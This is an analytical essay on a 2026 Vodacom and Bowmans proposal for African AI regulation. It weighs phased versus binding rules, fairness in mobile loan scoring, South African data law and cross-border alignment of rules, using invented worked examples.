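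Vodacom's interests don't always favour weak regulation, however. Customers who distrust mobile money will use it less. Strict common rules might also suit Vodacom better than mild rules that differ in every country. It could even gain from duties that smaller competitors struggled to afford, because it can spread the cost of compliance over millions of accounts.

Vodacom also has knowledge that regulators need. Its staff see which frauds are spreading, how often customers share a phone, and what a chatbot gets wrong in a language with little training data. A regulator with few technical employees would struggle to write workable rules without this information. But the company can choose what to share. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for error rates and complaint records as well as policy advice, and by consulting borrowers and independent researchers about the same systems.

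Sami's remarks show the difference between a company's good intentions and a legal duty. He said in CIO South Africa that customers should know when they are interacting with AI, but for high-impact decisions he said only that Vodacom "may" preserve a route to final human intervention. A binding rule could give the refused trader a right to that intervention.

### Research on industry influence

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own benefit at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this could happen in the United States. The experts mainly worried that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions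 officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information that reaches policymakers.

The Vodacom and Bowmans paper may help set the agenda in South Africa, so the study is useful for deciding what to look for, but it cannot show that capture has happened there. The interviews recorded experts' opinions and did not measure how much companies had changed any law. They also concerned American policy on general-purpose AI, where the main companies develop the models, whereas Vodacom mostly uses AI in its services. Publishing a paper under one's own name is a fairly open form of influence, and charities and trade unions also try to set agendas.

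There is no public evidence of improper influence by either firm. A Bowmans lawyer's appointment to the South African review panel gives the firm access, but the minister made the appointment and *Bowmans Joins South African AI Association Advisory Board to Support Responsible AI* reported it openly. The evidence of capture would be stronger if the government revised its draft to adopt the firms' proposals on risk categories or timing against the weight of other submissions, without giving reasons. Close similarities in wording would not be enough, because many of these ideas, including risk tiers and phased duties, were in the South African draft months before the two firms published their paper.

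## October 2026: the paper's principles and its case for rules fitted to African conditions

Vodacom and Bowmans want AI governance to be based on protecting and promoting human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity throughout the life of an AI system. They also call for transparency, accountability, human oversight, fairness, privacy, security and proportionality. The paper itself was not accessible, so this account relies on the announcement carried by Gibson and on press reports. The full paper may define some of these principles more precisely.

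Hardly anyone opposes these principles. The OECD published a similar list in 2019 and UNESCO in 2021, and Yilma and Wodajo describe such lists as an early phase of AI governance, before legislation began. Disagreement usually starts when lawmakers have to turn a principle into a legal duty.

### What each principle would require

Respect for **human rights and dignity** would apply throughout an AI system's life, from collecting training data to retiring the model. Before building a scoring model, a phone lender that took the principle seriously would check whether the model could exclude a particular group or reveal private facts such as an illness. It would repeat the check after every major change and keep enough records for customers to contest decisions made by a model it had since replaced. Dignity is most at risk when a borrower falls behind, since a lender with access to her contacts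 can shame her in front of family and customers. The firms do not specify in the announcement who should do these checks or whether a bad result would stop a launch. Human-rights law binds governments first, so parliaments would have to decide how far a private lender owes the same duties.

**Transparency** can mean telling the market trader that software scored her, telling her why it refused her, or letting a regulator inspect the model. A lender can do the first with one line in its terms and conditions. The second takes more work, because a useful reason is one she can check and act on, such as "no money came into your account in three of the last six months" rather than "your score was too low". An inspection may require the lender to reveal trade secrets. Unless the law specifies which of these a lender must do, the lender will probably choose the easiest.

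**Accountability** requires someone to answer for a bad decision and put it right. This is difficult when a lender builds its service on another company's model, because the two companies can blame each other and the trader can't see inside either system. A simple rule would make the lender answer to the trader for every decision and leave it to recover the money from its supplier. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether she must prove that the lender was careless. If so, she will rarely win, because the lender holds nearly all the evidence.

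The cost of human oversight depends heavily on the wording of the requirement, because a company could use the term for reviewing every application or only the appeals. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing all of them would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 employees working eight-hour days. If the lender refuses a fifth of applicants and one in twenty of those appeals, eleven employees could review the appeals.

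The withdrawn South African draft was a little more specific. It required a "Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions, particularly where generative AI was involved, according to Mondaq's *Why you need to engage and comment on the draft South Africa*. People could still disagree about whether a small loan is a critical decision. Human review would also add very little unless the reviewer had the time and authority to overrule the model.

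**Fairness** has several definitions, and they conflict. Suppose a lender has 1,000 salaried applicants, of whom 800 would repay a loan, and 1,000 informal traders, whose income is less steady and of whom 600 would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve 800 salaried applicants and 600 traders, and the traders could reasonably complain of unequal treatment. If the law required equal approval rates and the lender approved 700 from each group, it would refuse at least 100 salaried applicants who would have repaid. It would also lend to at least 100 traders who would default, which would hurt both them and the lender.

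A regulator could instead require the lender to refuse the same share of people who would have repaid in both groups. This is probably closer to what most people mean by a fair lender, but it is hard to test because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The numbers here are invented, but the definitions conflict whenever groups repay at different rates, and the company will choose between them if the regulator doesn't.

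Data-protection law could supply most of the duties on **privacy**: collecting only what the decision needs, deleting it when it is no longer needed, and letting the trader correct mistakes. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* recommends data governance as a viable route to regulating AI on the continent, but also calls for an overhaul of existing rules to cover matters such as data quality, transparency and labour protections for data workers. It is harder to decide whether a lender should be allowed to read a customer's contact list with her consent when the alternative is no loan, because people who need money urgently are likely to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

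**Security** means protecting both the data and the model, for instance against fraudsters who pass money back and forth between accounts to raise their credit scores. A law would still have to specify how strong the protection must be and how soon a lender must tell customers about a breach.

**Proportionality** may be the most important word on the list because it has two meanings that favour different people. In human-rights law, a restriction on someone's rights must go no further than its purpose requires. A lender that could predict repayment equally well from payment history would therefore not be justified in reading a borrower's messages. In debates about regulation, proportionality usually means that the burden on a company should match the risk it creates, so a small lender might escape an expensive audit. A good law could include both meanings, but the firms don't define the term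 in the announcement, and a government could cite it in support of quite different bills.

### Changing a rule to suit local conditions

The firms argue that AI governance should take account of weak infrastructure, uneven digital literacy, many languages, informal economies and unequal access to technology, and they consider this critical to building public trust. Research ICT Africa, a non-profit think tank, has made a similar case in a framework by Pria Chetty and Araba Sey, which would ground AI policy in Africa's history and present circumstances, according to Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa*.

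The announcement gives no examples of how a particular rule would change. A duty to explain loan refusals can serve as an example, because each of the five conditions affects it differently.

Infrastructure affects how lenders can deliver the explanation. A European lender can put its reasons in an online account and assume the customer can open it, but many African customers use basic phones or can't afford data. An African law could require lenders to send the main reason and the appeal instructions free of charge, by text message or through the short menu codes that work on any phone. It could also stop lenders from recording a refusal when the network fails halfway through an application.

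To deal with uneven digital literacy, lawmakers could ask lenders to prove that customers understand the message explaining a refusal. The lender would test the message on a sample of real customers and rewrite it until, say, eight in ten could explain why the lender had refused them and how to appeal. This is more useful than a duty to write in "plain language", which a company's lawyers can satisfy without testing the message on customers. The lender could send a recorded message to customers who can't read.

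Language is harder, because a wrong explanation can leave the trader worse off than no explanation. If she speaks Luo and the lender's chatbot works well only in English and Swahili, the chatbot shouldn't generate its own explanation in Luo. A lender can usually group its refusals under a limited number of reasons, perhaps twenty. The law could require the lender to have each reason professionally translated and recorded in every language in which it advertises, and to have someone who speaks the trader's language call her if she has questions. Twenty reasons in ten languages make 200 short recordings, which a large lender could easily afford. The regulator could produce a standard set for small lenders.

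The South African draft was more optimistic about AI. According to Mondaq, the government wanted to use it for real-time translation across the country's 12 official languages. That would be cheaper than paying translators, but someone would have to test the software in each language before a lender relied on it to explain loan refusals.

Changing the evidence that lenders must consider would help the informal economy most. Fred Muhumuza, a lecturer at Makerere University in Kampala, warned African governments in 2020 against copying policies from Western economies, where "the formal sector is big with salaried workers", according to Techpoint Africa's *Africa's AI policy copy paste*. He was talking about recovery from the pandemic, but his point also applies to credit. A law could forbid lenders from counting the lack of a payslip against an applicant and require them to accept other evidence,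 such as suppliers' receipts or a savings group's records. Lenders could also report how often their models are wrong about people with seasonal incomes.

Because access to phones is unequal, some people share one or use a SIM card in a relative's name, so a lender's model may score a woman on her brother's spending. The law could let her tell the lender that the history isn't hers. It could also let her appeal in person at a shop or through a mobile-money agent, since an appeal available only in an app is useless to someone who has to borrow a phone.

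All five changes would require more of the lender than an ordinary duty to explain refusals. They would also cost money, and on a loan of a few dollars, one call from an employee could use up the profit. A lender might respond by charging more or rejecting risky applicants sooner, so it would be sensible to keep the expensive steps for customers who ask for them and automate the rest. Still, in this example at least, local conditions are a reason for a more demanding rule.

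### The three figures

The firms also use three figures to support their case. They name no source for any of them in the announcement.

The largest is a gain from AI of up to $1.5 trillion for African economies by 2030, provided that Africa wins 10% of the world market for the technology. This probably goes back to *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 study in which the accounting firm PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. The calculation is short:

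10% × $15.7 trillion = $1.57 trillion

The close match suggests that PwC may be the source, though it isn't proof, and $1.57 trillion would normally round up to $1.6 trillion. If PwC is the source, the firms have misdescribed its figure. PwC estimated extra economic output, from higher productivity and from people buying more and better products, not the size of the AI market, which would be far smaller. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, put that market at $189 billion in 2023 and projected $4.8 trillion for 2033. Growth at a steady rate would give about $1.8 trillion in 2030, and a tenth of that is $180 billion.

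The 10% share is also doubtful. Africa produces roughly 3% of the world's output, and 3% of PwC's total would be about $470 billion. In its regional breakdown, PwC assigned $1.2 trillion to Africa, Oceania and the smaller Asian markets combined, which is less than the firms' figure for Africa alone.

In December 2025, the African Development Bank published a newer forecast. It expects AI to add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035, about a third of what the continent now produces, if Africa has enough data, computing power, skills, trust and capital. The Vodacom and Bowmans figure is up to $1.5 trillion by 2030, which is about half of Africa's present output within roughly four years. Both figures are upper limits, but the bank's is easier to believe. Neither measures how much any particular kind of regulation would add or take away.

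According to the firms, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity but nearly 20% of its population. The population share is about right: on UN projections, Africa has around 1.6 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, or 19%. The data-centre share is an industry estimate that has circulated for several years, and people often credit earlier versions to Xalam Analytics, a research firm that covers African telecoms. If the true share were exactly 1%, the rest of the world would have about 23 times as much capacity per person:

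(99 ÷ 81) ÷ (1 ÷ 19) ≈ 23

This real gap supports some of the firms' argument. A law requiring every company to run its AI on servers inside the country would be hard to obey where there are few servers. But electricity and finance probably affect where companies build data centres more than AI law does. A lack of servers is also no reason to excuse a lender from testing its model for bias, because testing the kind of model that scores small loans takes little computing power.

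The third figure is that more than 5,900 companies "with a declared specialism in AI" operate in Africa. The wording suggests that the companies describe themselves this way, perhaps in a business directory. Such a count can include a consultancy that resells a foreign chatbot and miss a bank that runs its own models but doesn't advertise them. Tech in Africa gives a much lower number, about 2,400 organisations "driving AI innovation" on the continent. That figure appears to come from a 2022 report by the events and research company AI Media Group. There is no sign that the two counts used the same method, so the difference between them doesn't show that the number more than doubled in about four years.

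The firms treat this growth as evidence of urgency. They may well be right that companies are moving faster than lawmakers, but the number of companies is a poor measure of that gap. A more useful measure would be the number of loans, diagnoses and job applications that AI systems decide, but nobody seems to have counted those across Africa.

### The roles of government, industry and civil society

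Vodacom and Bowmans want governments, regulators, industry and civil society to develop AI governance together. In the announcement, they say companies contribute practical expertise in implementation, while public institutions provide the oversight and accountability that protect citizens. They do not give civil society a particular task.

Consumer groups could play a substantial role. A trader who is refused a loan sees only her own case, but a consumer group can collect fifty refusals from the same market and notice that the lender turned down nearly everyone who sells fresh food. Companies have little reason to look for such patterns once a product is profitable, and regulators often don't have the staff. A consumer group would need some access to data and the right to complain on behalf of many people at once. It would also need enough time to comment on draft rules, which is easier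 for a company with a public-policy department.

Njaaga reported in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on public participation, local languages, data ownership and AI's risks to democracy and inclusion. Like the Vodacom and Bowmans paper, the council's advice will not be binding.

Industry already has well-established channels. The South African Artificial Intelligence Association, which claims more than 4,800 members, brings together people from business, government, universities, start-ups and charities. Bowmans joined its advisory board in August 2026, and Robby Coelho, a partner at the firm, called this a chance to contribute to Africa's AI ecosystem, according to *Bowmans Joins South African AI Association Advisory Board to Support Responsible AI*.

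The firms' division of labour works only if public officials know enough to question what companies tell them. *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* says that policymakers need expertise in governing particular fields, as well as collaboration between disciplines. A regulator that depends on Vodacom to explain credit scoring can't easily tell Vodacom that its scoring is unfair. For a second opinion, it could hire a few specialists of its own, share them with other regulators or borrow them from universities.

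### The case against copying European law

The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma, of the University of Leeds, and Grace Mutung'u, of Strathmore University in Nairobi, also reject simple imitation of Europe. They say Africa needs AI legislation to address risks to individual rights, social cohesion and national security. In the article that allAfrica carried in June 2026, they raise two objections to how governments are going about it.

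Many African governments don't enforce the technology laws they already have. Many passed data-protection laws but never set up an authority to oversee them, or underfunded it. An AI law passed under the same conditions may have no more effect than the national AI strategies before it.

The second concerns where the rules come from. Africa's early data-protection and cybercrime laws drew directly on European texts, as did the Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills. Yilma and Mutung'u argue that drafters rarely considered local circumstances when they borrowed. They don't consider the European approach inherently bad, but say that it suits mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and that governments may adopt it mainly to look modern.

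The European AI Act, for example, relies on lenders to check their own credit models. This can work if a regulator can examine the results later and customers know how to complain. Where neither is true, the lender's own check is much less useful. An African government might therefore do better to require an independent test before a large lender uses a model, although it would first have to find qualified testers.

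Yilma and Mutung'u want governments, before they write a law, to find out how companies and public services use AI, who controls the data, who is harmed when a system fails, and whose interests are unprotected. One of their examples is automated content moderation, which performs poorly in African languages.

The paper's argument about enforcement is stronger than its argument about European origins. It suggests only that borrowing is "perhaps" why data-protection standards work badly, and a shortage of money would explain much of that failure. Borrowed law can also work. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 draws heavily on the EU's data-protection regulation. In September 2023 Kenya's data commissioner used it to fine Mulla Pride, a company behind two phone-lending apps, almost three million shillings. The company had sent threatening messages to people whose contact details it had obtained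 from others. In that case, having a commissioner with staff and a willingness to act mattered more than the law's origin.

Techpoint Africa cites Nigeria's 2019 data-protection regulation as an example of a copied policy. Nigeria's parliament passed a full data-protection act in 2023, which suggests that a country can treat a borrowed text as a first draft and improve it. Borrowing also saves a small ministry drafting time and lets its officials learn from European court rulings and mistakes. Exporters that already comply with the EU's rules don't have to learn a second set.

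Vodacom's comments on the European AI Act have been fairly mild. When Mosa Thekiso made the case for an African approach in 2024, the article on Vodacom's site described the Act as a law under which "the rights of workers and citizens will be protected". In their 2026 announcement, the firms accept that international approaches offer valuable lessons, and the two scholars largely agree.

Vodacom and Bowmans share with the scholars Yilma and Mutung'u the premise that European law doesn't fit Africa, but they want regulation to develop alongside institutions. In their article, which the South African technology site Stuff also published, Yilma and Mutung'u urge governments to seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare until properly considered rules are in place. This would be stricter than the European Act, which permits high-risk systems that meet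 its requirements.

A moratorium would have serious drawbacks. Yilma and Mutung'u mention that Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Where specialists are scarce, switching off such a tool could leave some patients with no screening, and a person with undiagnosed tuberculosis can infect a whole household. A narrower ban would make more sense. Governments could bar AI systems from making final medical decisions alone, but let clinics keep using a screening tool that local trials have shown to be accurate, with a health worker confirming the result.

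### Whether local conditions can justify weaker protection

Companies can also use local conditions as an excuse. A lender, for example, could argue that written reasons are pointless because many customers can't read, that bias testing is impractical because data on informal workers are poor, and that human review is too expensive for small loans. Each argument rests on a fact about African markets, but accepting it would leave the trader with fewer rights than a borrower in Spain because she is poorer, even though a wrong refusal may hurt her more.

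Yilma and Wodajo raise a related worry, arguing that Africa's policymakers would be "settling for less" than their counterparts elsewhere unless governments follow national strategies with robust governance. Vodacom's interests make the concern reasonable in this case, and van Rooyen read the Vodacom and Bowmans paper as a pitch for lighter rules than the EU's.

The firms put human rights first among their principles, and they do not ask governments in the announcement to exempt lenders from fairness or oversight. Overly heavy rules can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. If compliance costs push small lenders out of the market, a trader may end up with an informal moneylender who charges far more and explains nothing. The Smart Africa Alliance, a group of African governments that works on digital policy, warns in a passage quoted by Tech in Africa that uninformed governance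 can produce overregulation that stifles innovation, while too little regulation destroys trust.

But a company can endorse a list of principles without committing to anything, so the reply depends on what the firms would accept in a bill. A reasonable test is whether a local adjustment changes how a company delivers a protection or removes the protection. Under that test, a lender could replace a written explanation with a recorded one in Luo, because the trader would still learn why it refused her, but it could not drop the explanation because she can't read. A company that wants to remove a duty should have to show that the duty would not work locally and propose something else that protects the same person.

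A shortage of enforcement staff is the hardest condition to fit into this test, since a right that no one enforces gives little protection. Even then, a government can cut back on inspections before it cuts back on rights. A regulator with three technical employees can't audit fifty lenders every year, but it could require all fifty to publish how many applicants they refuse, how many appeal and how many appeals succeed, and then audit the two whose figures look worst.

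## The proposal to phase regulation in, and the case for binding rules now

Weak regulators are also a reason for the firms' proposal to introduce regulation in stages. In the announcement that Gibson carried, Vodacom's Ayman Essam said that regulatory approaches should evolve with the capacity of institutions and with technology. He added that "a phased approach can help create certainty and safeguards while enabling innovation". The announcement does not set out the stages, their dates or what would trigger a move from one to the next, and it leaves open whether companies would have any binding duties in the first stage.

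If the full paper doesn't set out stages either, governments could cite it in support of very different policies. One could require lenders to explain refusals from 2027 and to pay for outside audits from 2028. Another could publish voluntary guidance and wait for its regulator to grow. Both approaches would be phased, but only the first would give the market trader rules to rely on. Companies also wouldn't get much of the certainty Essam promises them.

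### Four ways to stage a law

A law can phase regulation in by date, naming the day on which each duty starts, as the European AI Act does. Anyone can then check whether a government has kept to the schedule, but the day may arrive before regulators or companies are ready. The EU ran into this problem and postponed the duties on credit scoring by sixteen months.

A government could phase rules in by sector, starting with banks and hospitals, which regulators already inspect, and leaving shops and farms until later. This would suit the South African plan that Baker McKenzie described in February, which relied on existing regulators. It would be harder to apply to products that span several sectors. An overdraft from a mobile operator is a telecoms product, a payment service and a loan, so the operator has a reason to argue that it belongs in whichever sector is regulated last.

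Phasing by risk class regulates the most dangerous uses first. The withdrawn South African draft partly took this approach. According to Bowmans, its first stage included draft requirements for uses with unacceptable risk. This order protects people soonest where a mistake would hurt them most. But the government has to settle its list of risky uses before anything else can start, and companies will lobby hard over it.

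**Phasing by regulator capacity** would start duties once the regulator can enforce them, which is closest to Essam's wording. The law would need a test of capacity that outsiders can check. For example, the regulator might have to employ ten people able to examine a scoring model, publish instructions for testing one, and answer complaints within 60 days. A deadline would keep a staff shortage from postponing the law indefinitely. The duties could start when the regulator passed the test or on 1 January 2029, whichever came first.

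### Is the proposal lighter than the European Act?

On the day of the announcement, Van Rooyen described the paper as pitching "a lighter rulebook than the EU's". The announcement doesn't mention the EU. It comes closest to that description in its call for proportionality, the staged start and Essam's remark that protection must be balanced with innovation, which are all compatible with lighter rules. But the firms also ask for human oversight and stronger protections across borders, and they don't name any European duty that African countries should drop.

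Other outlets emphasized other points. Whitehead (2026), in *Vodacom and Bowmans Call for African-Shaped, Phased Approach to AI Regulation*, stressed the phased approach, while Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group calls for African-centric AI governance to reflect continental realities* reported a call for the "urgent establishment" of new frameworks. Van Rooyen may have drawn on passages in the full paper that the announcement leaves out. "Lighter" is a reasonable guess about what Vodacom would like, given its interests, but the announcement doesn't confirm it.

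"Lighter" can also mean that a law has fewer duties, smaller fines or a later start. An African country could now easily be stricter than Europe on timing. The European duties on credit scoring start in December 2027, so a country that introduced similar ones in the middle of that year would be ahead.

Some commentators openly oppose following Europe. Van Staden (2025), in *Apeing Brussels is no way to unlock South Africa's AI potential*, urged South Africa to pause before blindly copying European regulation. Vodacom's public statements have been more careful.

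### The argument for going slowly

Governments everywhere have been trying to encourage innovation while limiting the risks of AI, a debate that *Towards Ethical AI Regulation in Africa* (Fokane, 2024) linked to the spread of generative AI. The announcement doesn't explain why regulation should be phased in, but the usual argument is roughly that it's better to start with a few duties and add more as regulators learn. On this view, regulators have few experts, and laws that nobody enforces achieve little and may lead companies to ignore later ones. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small firms, and detailed rules written today may soon be wrong because the technology keeps changing.

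The shortage of experts is a good reason to delay duties that depend on them, such as official approval of every scoring model, but not to delay other duties. A regulator doesn't need a data scientist to check whether a lender told a trader why it refused her, or whether the lender has a working complaints line. Waiting may also prolong the shortage, because a regulator with no AI duties to enforce will struggle to persuade a finance ministry that it needs AI staff.

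Unenforced law is a serious problem too. Whitehead (2026), in *When Governance Architecture Is Not Governance*, concluded that Africa had real AI momentum without real governance beneath it. But voluntary guidance does even less to solve this problem, because a regulator can't enforce guidance however many people it employs. A binding duty at least lets a customer or consumer group go to court when the regulator does nothing. Few people would sue alone over a small loan, so this depends heavily on whether the law allows collective claims.

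The cost argument is strongest for small lenders. As an invented example, suppose an outside audit costs R600,000 a year. A lender with 2,000 applications a month would pay R25 per application, and a lender with 200,000 a month would pay 25 cents. That may justify giving the small lender more time or a cheaper test, but it doesn't justify the same delay for a company of Vodacom's size. A law could phase in its duties according to the number of applicants a company scores, so that large lenders start first and small ones can copy their methods.

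Europe's experience gives some support to the point about changing technology. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. But there may never be a convenient time to regulate a fast-changing technology. Broad duties go out of date more slowly than specific tests, so the pace of change supports the principle-based law that Michalsons favours, with a review every two or three years, more than it supports waiting.

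Together, these points make a fair case for phasing in audits, technical standards and duties on small firms, but a much weaker case for a first stage with no binding duties.

### What happened when South Africa and South Korea delayed

South Africa has already tried a long phase-in with its data law, the Protection of Personal Information Act, which the president signed in November 2013. The Act let the president set different start dates for different sections, with no deadline. The sections that created the Information Regulator took effect in April 2014, but its first members didn't take office until December 2016. Most of the duties on companies and public bodies began on 1 July 2020. Organisations had one more year to comply, so enforcement started on 1 July 2021, more than seven and a half years after the Act was signed.

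The delay left people exposed. In October 2017, a security researcher found the identity numbers of more than 60 million South Africans, living and dead, in a database on an open web server. The regulator had existed for ten months but didn't yet have the power to fine anyone. It issued its first fine in July 2023, charging the Department of Justice R5 million for failing to comply with an order to improve its security after a breach in 2021.

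It is hard to see why enforcement had to wait until 2021, even though a new regulator takes time to set up and nobody could have enforced the Act properly in 2014. Organisations learned when they would have to comply only when the president announced the date in 2020. A start date that depends on readiness and has no deadline can slip for years, as the Act's did, without anyone formally deciding to abandon the law.

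South Korea, which allAfrica's *AI Has Arrived in South Africa's Boardrooms* (2026) names among the countries with binding AI legislation, chose a much shorter wait. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, but the duties applied from the start. They include risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, a category that covers loan screening.

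If the Korean government keeps to that plan, the earliest fines would come in late January 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the approach works. The maximum fine is also low, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large lender could treat as a business expense. South Korea's government also has far more technical staff than most African governments. But introducing the duty before the fines doesn't require much money. An African regulator could spend the first year answering questions and issuing warnings, while customers already had the right to an explanation.

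### Olorunju's case for binding rules

Nokuthula Olorunju, a South African attorney and research fellow at Research ICT Africa, argues for acting sooner. She received her doctorate from the University of Cape Town on 8 September 2026 for her thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Bias and the Rule of Law*. She finished it before Vodacom and Bowmans published their paper, and it doesn't address the government's redraft of its AI policy. But TechCentral pointed out that her conclusions conflict with that redraft, which the government is deliberately making light-touch.

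Olorunju rejects voluntary principles mainly because they lack the force of law. Companies that regulate themselves can choose the principles that fit most easily with what they already do. A lender might publish a commitment to security, which protects its money, but say nothing about explaining why it refuses loans. She therefore thinks the government has a duty to pass enforceable rules for the areas that companies would leave out.

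The thesis also blames fragmentation, weak implementation and legal silos for allowing misuse of AI. Laws may give two bodies conflicting mandates, or leave people unsure which one authorises a system. According to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026), she thinks people will probably exploit a gap in the law if they can. For example, a trader's complaint about the phone lender refusing a loan could concern the credit regulator, the Information Regulator and the Human Rights Commission, and each could reasonably send the trader to another.

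Olorunju would base the rules on South Africa's constitution, which is the supreme law, so courts can strike down legislation that conflicts with it. The constitution protects privacy and forbids unfair discrimination by private parties, including lenders, as well as by government bodies. An AI statute based on those rights would start from protections that South Africans already have and that a later government couldn't remove with an ordinary bill.

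Her main proposals, as IT-Online summarised them, are to:

- clarify which institution is responsible for what;
- set up an AI oversight body with experts from several disciplines, without duplicating existing bodies;
- require companies that build or use AI to demonstrate that they comply with human-rights standards throughout a system's life;
- assess AI systems and give people a way to complain about misuse.

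She wants compliance to be more than an annual "tick-box" exercise. She also wants public information about AI in all 12 official languages.

Olorunju analysed legal ideas, South African law and other countries' approaches. That is a sound way to find gaps in the law, but it doesn't measure how often companies exploit them, so her prediction about gaps is plausible but unproven. The oversight body could also make things worse if parliament created it without taking powers away from other bodies, because the trader would then have to deal with a fourth office.

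Some lawyers and commentators think the existing system is in better shape. ENS's *The architecture of trust* (2026), a sponsored article by a law firm, calls South Africa's framework for AI accountability "fragmented, not failing" and puts much of the responsibility on company boards. In *Regulating AI*, De Vos (2026) argues that the country doesn't need new AI laws, only the evidence to apply its existing ones when AI causes harm. He is right that getting evidence is a real obstacle, but the company usually holds it, and if a lender keeps no record of how its model scored the trader, a court can't recover it later. Lenders would have to be required to keep these records, and that requirement would itself be a binding rule, though a modest one.

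Olorunju (2026) doesn't dispute that South Africa has plenty of law, but wrote in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country "lacks uniformity and coherence". Gibson (2026) reported in *Reform proposed for SA's data laws* that another University of Cape Town study similarly found the country's data law fragmented and outdated.

Her thesis shares more with the Vodacom and Bowmans paper than the contrast between "binding" and "phased" suggests. Olorunju concludes that there is no perfect way to regulate AI and that countries should start with what they can realistically implement. She wants adaptable rules, room for innovation, a role for existing regulators, and lessons from abroad without wholesale copying. The firms say much the same. She also sees some benefit in South Africa's slow start, because the country could watch others. But she told the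 university's news service that waiting too long could lead to "copy-and-paste" laws with no connection to South Africa.

The disagreement is about the first stage. Olorunju argues that whatever a country starts with should be enforceable. The firms don't rule that out in the announcement, and they could resolve the disagreement by naming the duties they would accept from the first day.

### What South African law already says about automated decisions

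A lender in South Africa would not be free of duties while it waited for an AI law. Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act limits decisions that a computer makes alone. It applies when three things are true:

1. The decision has legal consequences for a person or affects them substantially.
2. It rests solely on automated processing of personal information.
3. The processing is meant to profile the person, for instance their creditworthiness, health or performance at work.

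The lender's scoring model appears to meet all three conditions. The section also covers scoring with a fixed formula, because it doesn't mention AI.

There is an exception for decisions connected with a contract. If the lender approves the loan, it has met the trader's request and can rely on the exception. If the lender refuses, it must protect her interests by letting her make representations about the decision and telling her enough about the underlying logic to do so. For example, if the model marked her down because no money came into her account in January, she could explain that her market closes every January and send a supplier's receipts for the other months.

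South Africa's National Credit Act lets lenders choose their own scoring models, but not ones that sort people by race, sex or any other ground on which the constitution forbids unfair discrimination. Under the country's equality legislation, once a complainant has shown a basic case of discrimination, the company must prove that it didn't discriminate or that it acted fairly.

These laws still leave large gaps. A lender could try to escape section 71 by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal, since the decision would then arguably not be solely automated. The section also doesn't guarantee that a person will consider the trader's representations. Kenya's data law is stronger here because it lets people ask for a new decision that isn't based solely on automated processing. Section 71 doesn't require a lender to test its model for bias before using it, either. A trader can complain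 only about her own refusal, and she may not know that software was involved.

The Legal Quorum calls the data law "woefully inadequate" for AI, citing algorithmic bias, opaque decisions and the difficulty of enforcing people's rights against complex systems. That seems too harsh on section 71, which gives a refused borrower a useful right on paper, but the criticism about enforcement is fairer. *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws* (Davis and Trott, 2024) also uses South Africa to study how far data law can regulate AI.

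The Information Regulator could fill some of the gaps without a new act of parliament. The data law allows it to issue a binding code of conduct for an industry after consulting those affected, and the code must include safeguards for automated decisions where relevant. A code for phone lenders could require a free appeal to a trained employee. Regulation would still be phased in, with binding duties in the first phase.

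### What two years of guidance could cost borrowers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lender makes 200,000 automated loan decisions a month and wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, meaning people who would have repaid. The government issues only voluntary guidance for 24 months, and the lender changes nothing:

200,000 × 2% × 24 = 96,000 wrongful refusals

The delay affects 96,000 people if each refusal concerns a different person, and fewer if some people applied more than once.

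That calculation leaves out existing law, but section 71 makes little difference because too few people know about their rights under it. If a tenth of the people wrongly refused used those rights and half of them got the decision reversed, the lender would correct 4,800 refusals and 91,200 would stand.

Now suppose the government imposes early duties only on high-risk uses. From the seventh month, the lender must test its credit model, tell every refused applicant how to appeal and have an employee consider each appeal. It has no new duties for its chatbot or other low-risk software. Testing cuts the rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 1.5%, which is 3,000 a month. Four in ten of the people wrongly refused now appeal, and half of them still succeed.

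| Rules over 24 months | Wrongful refusals | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance only, existing rights unused | 96,000 | 0 | 96,000 |
| Guidance plus existing law | 96,000 | 4,800 | 91,200 |
| Existing law, then early duties from month 7 | 78,000 | 12,000 | 66,000 |

Early duties would therefore spare 25,200 people compared with existing law. Most people wrongly refused would still lose out, partly because the duties start six months late and partly because many never appeal. A longer delay would be far worse. If guidance lasted about 91 months, as long as South Africa took to start enforcing its data law, the lender would wrongly refuse some 364,000 applications.

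Strict duties could also backfire if testing and appeals made small loans unprofitable and the lender turned away people it would otherwise have approved. Over the 18 months in which the duties apply, the gain of 25,200 would disappear if the lender refused an extra 1,400 good applicants a month, or 0.7% of all applications. This small margin is the best argument for keeping the first duties cheap. A regulator could watch for the problem by requiring lenders to report monthly approvals by loan size, starting at least six months before the duties begin.

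## The proposal for common rules across African countries

Vodacom and Bowmans want African governments to align their AI rules. Without alignment, a lender that works in several countries may have to prove the same things about its model to several regulators, each with its own forms and definitions. In the announcement that Gibson carried, the two firms propose common principles, terminology and risk classifications, with room for each country to address local circumstances. They expect this to give companies more certainty and to strengthen protections across borders.

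Common principles would be the easiest to agree on and would change the least. Common terminology would change more, for instance by settling whether a fixed scoring formula counts as AI. A shared risk classification would matter most, because it would determine which systems the strict duties apply to.

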